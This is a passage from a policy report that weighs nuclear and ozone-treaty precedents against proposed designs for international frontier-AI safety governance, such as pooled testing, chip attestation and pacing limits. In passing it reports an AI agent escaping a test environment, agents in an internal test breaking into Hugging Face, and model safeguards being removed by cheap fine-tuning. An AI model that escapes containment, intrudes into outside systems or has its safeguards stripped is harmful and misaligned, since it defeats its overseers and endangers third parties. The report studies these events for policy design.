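The suppliers then damaged their own case by making an exception for India, which had still not joined the treaty and had tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008, under strong American pressure, they let members sell it civilian nuclear technology. India promised to separate its civilian and military sites and let inspectors into the civilian ones. A country such as Egypt, which had given up nuclear weapons in return for access, could reasonably ask what it had gained. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, got no such exception. India applied to join the suppliers' club in 2016, and China has helped to keep it out.

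Even so, nearly every state joined the treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than governments feared in the 1960s. The IAEA helps members use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment and crop research. Its inspections also give each country assurance about its neighbours' nuclear programmes that it could not get alone.

Argentina and Brazil long rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and by 1998 both had joined the treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each country helped inspect its rival before accepting the global rules, though neither gained the status the treaty gives the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Changes of government and economic pressure also contributed to their decisions to join.

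Such a bargain is harder to copy for AI than for nuclear technology. A hospital can use medical isotopes without owning anything like a bomb, but nobody can separate the peaceful uses of a model like Mythos from the dangerous ones so cleanly. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but not a model's parameters. Chips are a closer match, but they have far more ordinary uses than enrichment plants do.

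The treaty was also able to divide countries by date, because a nuclear explosion is a clear event. If governments froze the list of permitted frontier developers as of January 2027, they would give a few American and Chinese companies the status India objected to, with no similarly clear event to justify the cutoff.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. Americans were using over a kilogram of CFCs per person a year. The protocol gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. A country of 100 million people could therefore use almost 30,000 tonnes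 a year and still qualify.

India and China did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Their people were just beginning to buy refrigerators, and the two governments did not want to pay to replace chemicals that other countries had used cheaply for decades. The countries that signed the protocol in 1987 promised to help developing countries with finance and substitutes, but they did not set up a fund.

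At a meeting in London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense that the protocol causes. Suppose a refrigerator factory in Pune could replace its production line with one that uses CFCs for $2 million, or with one that doesn't for $2.6 million. The fund would pay the $600,000 difference. The factory would pay the remaining $2 million, since it would have needed a new line anyway.

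The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. Developing and rich countries have seven seats each on its executive committee. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of both groups, so donors cannot outvote the countries receiving the money.

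The London text also says that whether developing countries carry out their duties "will depend upon" the effective delivery of finance and technology. This condition is a stronger version of the G77's demand that AI principles be "accompanied by" support, and rich countries accepted it in a binding treaty.

| Chemicals | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Phased out by 1994 | Phased out by 2010 |
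| CFCs | Phased out by 1996 | Phased out by 2010 |
| HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate | First cuts from 2019 | Use frozen from 2024 or 2028 |

When negotiators set deadlines for HFCs, they stopped treating developing countries as a single group with a single interest. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, most of them very hot and worried about the cost of air conditioning, got until 2028. China, Brazil and most African countries accepted 2024.

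Trade restrictions, as well as funding and extra time to comply, gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. The ban restricted trade for environmental reasons, but any country could avoid it by joining on known terms or by showing that it met the same limits. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

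Companies also stood to gain from international controls on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the controls and sold substitutes. Indian manufacturers later complained about the price foreign companies charged for the technology to make a substitute coolant. The promise of technology transfer was harder to keep than the promise of money, because private companies held the patents. Governments that promise access to frontier models would have the same problem, because private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic control the models.

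Delayed deadlines are safer for some dangers than for others. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so a few more years of modest use in Kenya did little harm. But a single frontier AI model could cause a disaster, and giving a developer anywhere ten extra years before it had to test such a model would expose people in Kenya as much as anyone else. A delay would be much safer for paperwork requirements, or for rules on products such as credit scoring, where the harm is smaller and mostly local.

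Paying for added costs would also achieve less for AI than it did for CFCs. Indian factories were already using CFCs and had to replace equipment, whereas almost no company in a developing country outside China has a frontier model to test. A fund that covered only the extra cost of complying would therefore have little to pay for. It would not buy the chips, skills and access that the G77 is asking for, because countries lack those with or without safety rules. China received the most money from the ozone fund, which would be hard to justify for AI because Chinese companies are among the leading developers.

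Compliance with the CFC ban was also easier to check than compliance with AI safety rules would be. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Air sampling can't detect an illicit training run, and a company that skipped its safety tests could go unnoticed until its model caused damage.

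## Which safety designs could win broad support?

The ozone treaty offered developing countries money, extra time and a vote as well as duties, and in the end every government joined. Developing countries have asked for a similar mixture on AI. Their statements amount to four tests of a safety design:

- narrow coverage: duties fall on the few developers of frontier models, and the design works even where the local regulator has no trained staff, which was the G77's worry in May 2026;
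- affordable compliance: a small developer that does come under a rule can pay for it and stay in business;
- a share in rule-making: countries can influence a rule before it is final, as Barbados, South Africa, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo all wanted in September;
- access to benefits and defences: countries get computing power, models and security tools, as the G77 and India have requested.

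A fifth test is that the design must reduce risk. Governments could pass the other four by requiring nothing and sharing everything, including models that help people hack into hospitals. One check is whether the design would have made the Hugging Face breach less likely or helped the victim respond. If not, it needs another justification to count as a safety measure.

### Limiting duties to the largest developers

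The EU, California, New York and Illinois already reserve their heaviest duties for the largest models or developers, and those developers pay for most of the work themselves. The companies have long favoured narrow coverage too. *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, accepted that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. It also warned against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

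The weak point is modification after the developer has finished a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safeguards of a commercial OpenAI model by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Such training uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, the threshold at which EU duties would pass to the person modifying it.

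Lowering the threshold to cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards would also cover every start-up that adapts a model for Kiswahili. It would be better to require the original developer to test, before release, how easily others can remove the safeguards and what the model can do without them. Regulators also need the power to apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

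### Pooled evaluations and mutual recognition

In a pooled system, governments run or commission the tests together and share the results. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes that regulators and the UN's Scientific Panel together develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and a minimum level of transparency. A ministry in Lusaka could then interpret a result without repeating the test.

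The cost need not be large. A pool that ran 30 external evaluations a year at €410,000 each, the top of The Future Society's range, would cost €12.3 million. If the largest developers had €100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of about €12 per €100,000 of revenue would cover it. A levy is safer than donations because a developer that dislikes a result cannot stop paying it. Donations would be the more likely source at the UN, however, which gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

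A pool could fail if its main funders chose the tests, or if developers gave its staff too little access to find anything. It could also cause an accident. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a test. A testing centre with poor security would endanger its host country, so some evaluations should stay in a few well-protected places while experts from other regions help design and judge them.

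Camelli and de Mooij suggest common minimum documents and model agreements for mutual recognition of test results, and a UN platform to help governments use them. The developer pays for one test, and governments pay to check that each other's testers are competent. A country keeps the right to ask for more, such as a test in its own languages.

If governments recognized each other's frontier tests, AI developers could look for the most lenient tester, just as shipowners can register their vessels in countries with lax inspections. To guard against this, participating governments would have to repeat a sample of each other's tests and suspend recognition when the results could not be reproduced. This design fits well with the G77's call for approaches that work together without being identical, though the group has not explicitly asked for mutual recognition of frontier tests.

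### Regional bodies that certify compliance

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, has the most detailed plan for giving developing countries control of certification. The plan is based on the argument that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and software nobody monitors. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which is directly relevant. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools, but this is much weaker evidence of what governments do when they can't get a frontier model.

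The plan relies on "attestation", in which a chip produces a signed record of the work it has done. A record could show that a developer used less than a certain amount of compute, for example, without revealing the model or its data. Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

- chips must log every training run above a set size, well below the frontier;
- the most capable models may run only on approved installations, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies;
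- chips must report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they miss the deadline.

Authorities under the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America would check the records, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. Smaller countries would share technical staff through consortia, much as regional registries already distribute internet addresses. Development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds would pay for trials in public services such as health and farming.

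This would give developing countries real authority over verification, but the technology is not ready for frontier models. Existing protected computing environments mostly use ordinary processors, and Gomes cites measurements in which AI chips ran models about twelve times faster. Chips without attestation will also stay in use for years. Gomes concedes that governments could use the controls to spy on researchers or shut down rivals, and wants public logs, expiry dates for the rules, seats for civil society, and a requirement that several parties approve any shutdown.

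A frontier model that can run only on approved installations is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, so the plan protects openness mainly for smaller models. The plan also depends on regional politics. A Mercosur authority would need agreement from both Argentina, whose president rejects state control of AI, and Brazil, whose Senate has approved a detailed AI law. ASEAN looks more promising, because Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could use a trusted certificate to argue for better terms on American chips.

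A record of computing work does not show that a model is safe, either. Certifiers would still need evaluations of what the model does, so regional certification works best when it builds on a testing pool.

### A capacity fund tied to safety duties

Since few countries have a frontier developer to compensate, a fund for AI would have to pay for testers, security staff, incident reporting and test questions in local languages. A levy of 0.1 percent on €100 billion of revenue would raise €100 million a year. If 50 countries shared this equally, each would receive €2 million, enough to employ 20 specialists at an assumed €60,000 each and spend €800,000 on computing and tests.

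People already disagree about who should pay. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil-society groups from developing countries, asked governments in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. They blamed both American and Chinese companies for dominating the industry, so by that reasoning Chinese developers would owe money too.

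If a donor misses a payment to the fund, it would be safer to suspend only the work expected of poorer governments, such as staffing a reporting office, and still require the largest developers to test their models. If the developers' duties also depended on the fund being full, one late payment would suspend the tests that protect everyone.

### Shared public compute

The same coalitions want a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment none could easily afford alone. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes it as a network of research centres with a central hub, open to innovators and researchers from developing countries. Camelli and de Mooij propose something similar, with regional hubs, shared computing, multilingual data and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits.

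A modest version is affordable. One thousand H100 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $30 million, plus the cost of the building and networking, and roughly $1.3 million a year for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips ran 70 percent of the time, they would provide about 6 million chip-hours a year, enough for 6,000 projects of 1,000 chip-hours each. Commercial cloud credits would be quicker to arrange but would leave the same few companies in control.

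Such a centre would add little danger. All 1,000 chips would need to run at full speed for nearly four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a manager would be very unlikely to miss an attempt to train a frontier model. The centre would also do little to reduce risk unless it reserved computing time for safety research. The more ordinary dangers are that well-connected institutes get most of the computing time, that nobody budgets for replacing the chips, and that the United States adds the host country to its licensing list.

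### Guaranteed access to defensive tools

Security teams anywhere can now apply to Anthropic for access to its most capable hacking models, but the company still decides, and the US government can overrule it. A guarantee would add published criteria, a deadline for an answer and reasons for any refusal. The developer's home government would also have to promise not to cut off approved defenders without notice. That promise is the most valuable part because, as *Access is Not Safety* points out, even Europe's best cyber capability comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke.

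The criteria should count the share of a country's people who rely on a system as well as the total number. Otherwise a payment network that serves all of Rwanda will rank below one that serves a tenth of India.

Computing is a small part of the cost. If a national payment system has 10 million lines of code, at an assumed ten tokens a line, Mythos 5.2 could read it once for about $800 at Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens. Repeated attempts and the model's output would multiply that many times, but the larger expense is paying engineers to check and repair what it finds, which a capacity fund could cover.

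A security agency could misuse the tool against journalists or a neighbouring state. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the model on their own servers, recording its use and limiting each team to code it is responsible for. Relying on foreign servers will not suit every country, though. India, for example, requires payment data to be stored domestically.

### An international institution

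The September Call for Control proposed exploring a new international institution. Gomes borrows from nuclear inspection to describe how one might work. Developers would declare the compute they used, the model's type and size, the evaluations they had completed and any limits on the model's use. Unusual computing patterns, missing reports or a very large training run would lead to closer inspection. A developer that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem. It could then lose its certificate and, in serious cases, face coordinated export controls.

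For a country with no frontier laboratory, the main gains would be a vote, access to inspection findings and somewhere to contest a decision like Washington's June order. The main weakness would be enforcement, because only the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could impose the strongest penalty. A small state could help set the rules but still be unable to make a large one obey them.

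Experts with ties to both China and the West have shown interest in giving the UN a central role. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred system. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another at the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, a Brazilian university and Sri Lanka's cybersecurity agency. They also criticised export controls and "technological blockades", so an institution that punished violations mainly by restricting chips might lose Chinese support.

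The UN process is a slow route to such a body. Camelli and de Mooij want the Global Dialogue to produce a roadmap by its second session in May 2027, with annexes that governments can negotiate. But they note that the UN designed the Dialogue for exchanging views, not for negotiating. Governments would have to change that mandate or negotiate elsewhere.

### The companies' pacing proposals

Frontier developers made their own proposals in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the company, limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the frontier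 as a whole.

OpenAI proposed a way to measure the pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For N tokens of text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they showed they could monitor models of that strength.

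Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November and added that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not propose an initial limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaches. They also said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt the company competitively.

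Perplexity measures only the early stage of training. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Perplexity can therefore miss differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit on perplexity could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

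Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still grew about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year under the limit would still bring about six months of normal progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. This restriction would also cover later training, but someone would have to decide which work counts as safety research.

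A limit on frontier models would not restrict a laboratory in Bengaluru until its own models reached the limit, and would give it time to catch up. Defenders everywhere would also have more time to fix their software. But Amodei's plan keeps American export controls in place while the United States seeks an agreement with China. For countries subject to those controls, that comes close to what Ishaq Dar feared.

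The proposals also give other countries little say. Amodei wants "democratic governments and industry" to manage the pace together. India, Brazil and Kenya could claim a place on those terms, but Vietnam could not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. That commercial interest is a reason to have someone else set and check the limit, though it does not make the danger less real.

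So far the United States has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Binding audits would help people in Bangladesh as well as in the United States, even though Bangladesh had no part in writing them.

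### A partnership of middle-sized economies

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle-sized economies to build frontier models together, so they depend less on the United States and China. Members would pool chips, energy, data and researchers. Newer methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so the partners would not need one enormous site. Each member would have guaranteed access to the models and a say in how the partnership trained and controlled them.

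The plan has serious limits, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge several. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest distributed training methods work for the largest models. The partnership would not automatically put safety first. It would also need chips designed by American companies, and if it succeeded, it would add another competitor at the frontier.

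India could join as a builder. Kenya could more realistically offer renewable power, Kiswahili data and evaluators in return for access and a vote on safety tests. Unless the founders create a junior membership of this kind, most developing countries would only gain another foreign supplier. That would still be useful, since a second or third supplier would have reduced the disruption when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

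### How the designs compare

In the table, G marks a judgement based on what developing-country governments have requested or objected to, and I marks an inference from how the design works. All the judgements about risk are inferences, because the governments that asked for testing did not estimate how much harm it would prevent.

| Design | Narrow coverage | Affordable | Share in rule-making | Access | Reduces risk |
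|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the largest developers | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | No (G) | No (I) | Yes (I) |
| Pooled evaluations | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (G) | Yes (I) |
| Mutual recognition | Depends on the rule (I) | Yes (I) | Partly (I) | Little (I) | Only with good testers (I) |
| Regional certification | Partly (I) | Uncertain (I) | Yes (G) | Partly (I) | Unproven (I) |
| Capacity fund | Yes (I) | Yes (G) | If recipients vote (I) | Yes (G) | Partly (I) |
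| Shared public compute | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | If users help run it (I) | Yes (G) | Little (I) |
| Guaranteed defensive tools | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | No (I) | Yes (G) | Yes, with some misuse risk (I) |
| International institution | Depends on its rules (I) | Depends on funding (I) | Yes (G) | Partly (I) | If large states comply (I) |
| Company pacing limits | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | No (G) | No (I) | Partly (I) |
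| Model-building partnership | Yes (I) | No, for poor countries (I) | Members only (I) | Members only (I) | Uncertain (I) |

No single design meets every criterion. The most promising combination is testing duties for the largest developers, a shared testing pool in which developing countries help choose the tests, and guaranteed access for defenders, with a fund to pay for staff. Mutual recognition would keep costs down as more countries adopted their own rules. None of this requires attestation chips or a new treaty, although a treaty could make it harder to withdraw.

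### One developer under three designs

Suppose a company in Bengaluru with €10 million in annual revenue trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP and sells it in India, the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia. It later trains another with just over 10^25 FLOP. The table uses The Future Society's estimates for evaluations and quality management, and assumes €30,000 for basic documentation and €20,000 for a regional certificate. The rules are hypothetical.

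| Design | Bill at 10^24 FLOP | Share of revenue | Bill just above 10^25 FLOP | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country tests every model separately | €1,227,500 | 12.3% | €1,533,000 | 15.3% |
| Duties start at 10^25 FLOP, and one test counts in all five markets | €30,000 | 0.3% | €981,000 | 9.8% |
| The same threshold, with a pool paying for the external test and a regional body certifying the result | €50,000 | 0.5% | €863,000 | 8.6% |

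For the smaller model, the threshold saves the company almost all of its costs. For the larger model, the company saves €552,000 if all five markets accept a single test, while the pool and the regional body save it only another €118,000. The company still has to pay for its internal evaluation and quality management, which make up most of the bill. To help such developers, a pool would have to lend them testers and secure computing as well as pay for the external test.

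The regional certificate costs €20,000 more for a 10^24 FLOP model, but it may be worth buying. A bank in Jakarta has little reason to trust an unknown Indian company, and a recognised certificate could win that company the contract. The certificate should stay voluntary for models this small, because requiring it would create another barrier to entry.

If each test took two months and the company went through the five countries one after another, it would also wait ten months to reach its last market. A company in Nairobi that only adapted someone else's model would normally need no frontier tests under the two designs with a threshold, but under separate national testing it could have to pay the full cost.

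### Objections

Exemptions create loopholes. A large company could divide a project among subsidiaries, stop just below the threshold or distil a powerful model into a smaller one. Counting affiliated companies together would close the first loophole, and letting regulators extend the rules to dangerous exempt models would close some of the others. Governments should avoid exempting whole countries. If every laboratory in Kenya were exempt from testing, an American developer could rent a data centre outside Nairobi and train its riskiest model there. Exempting models with modest capabilities would give Kenyan companies nearly the same relief without opening this loophole.

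Funds can end up with the wrong people. Foreign consultants may take most of a training budget, or a minister may give the computing hours to a relative's company. Donors can also distort a fund by paying for work to prevent biological weapons attacks but nothing to prevent fraud. Requiring a majority of both donors and recipients to approve spending, as the ozone fund does, stops either side from controlling the money alone. Published contracts and independent audits make theft easier to spot. Some waste is still likely, but it would have to be very large to outweigh the value of a working cybersecurity team in a country that had none.

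Including more states in the negotiations may also make the rules weaker and slower to agree. That would be a strong objection if every state had a veto, but Mottley asked only for an opportunity to shape the rules. The largest developers could follow interim limits, with a fixed review date, while the talks continued.

The hardest problem is that the United States or China may refuse to take part. Other governments have some leverage because companies want to sell to them. The EU, India and Brazil could make recognised tests a condition of entering their markets, and smaller countries could accept the same results. American developers already have to meet the EU's rules, even if the White House opposes international control. Chinese developers that want customers in Africa and Asia would have a similar reason to take part.

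However, a buyers' club has little power over a model that nobody is selling. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal OpenAI test. Buyers could demand information about internal testing from any company that wants to sell them other models, but they could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou without its consent or its government's help. For protection against models in internal testing, countries without frontier laboratories depend on American and Chinese law and on how quickly their own defenders can respond.
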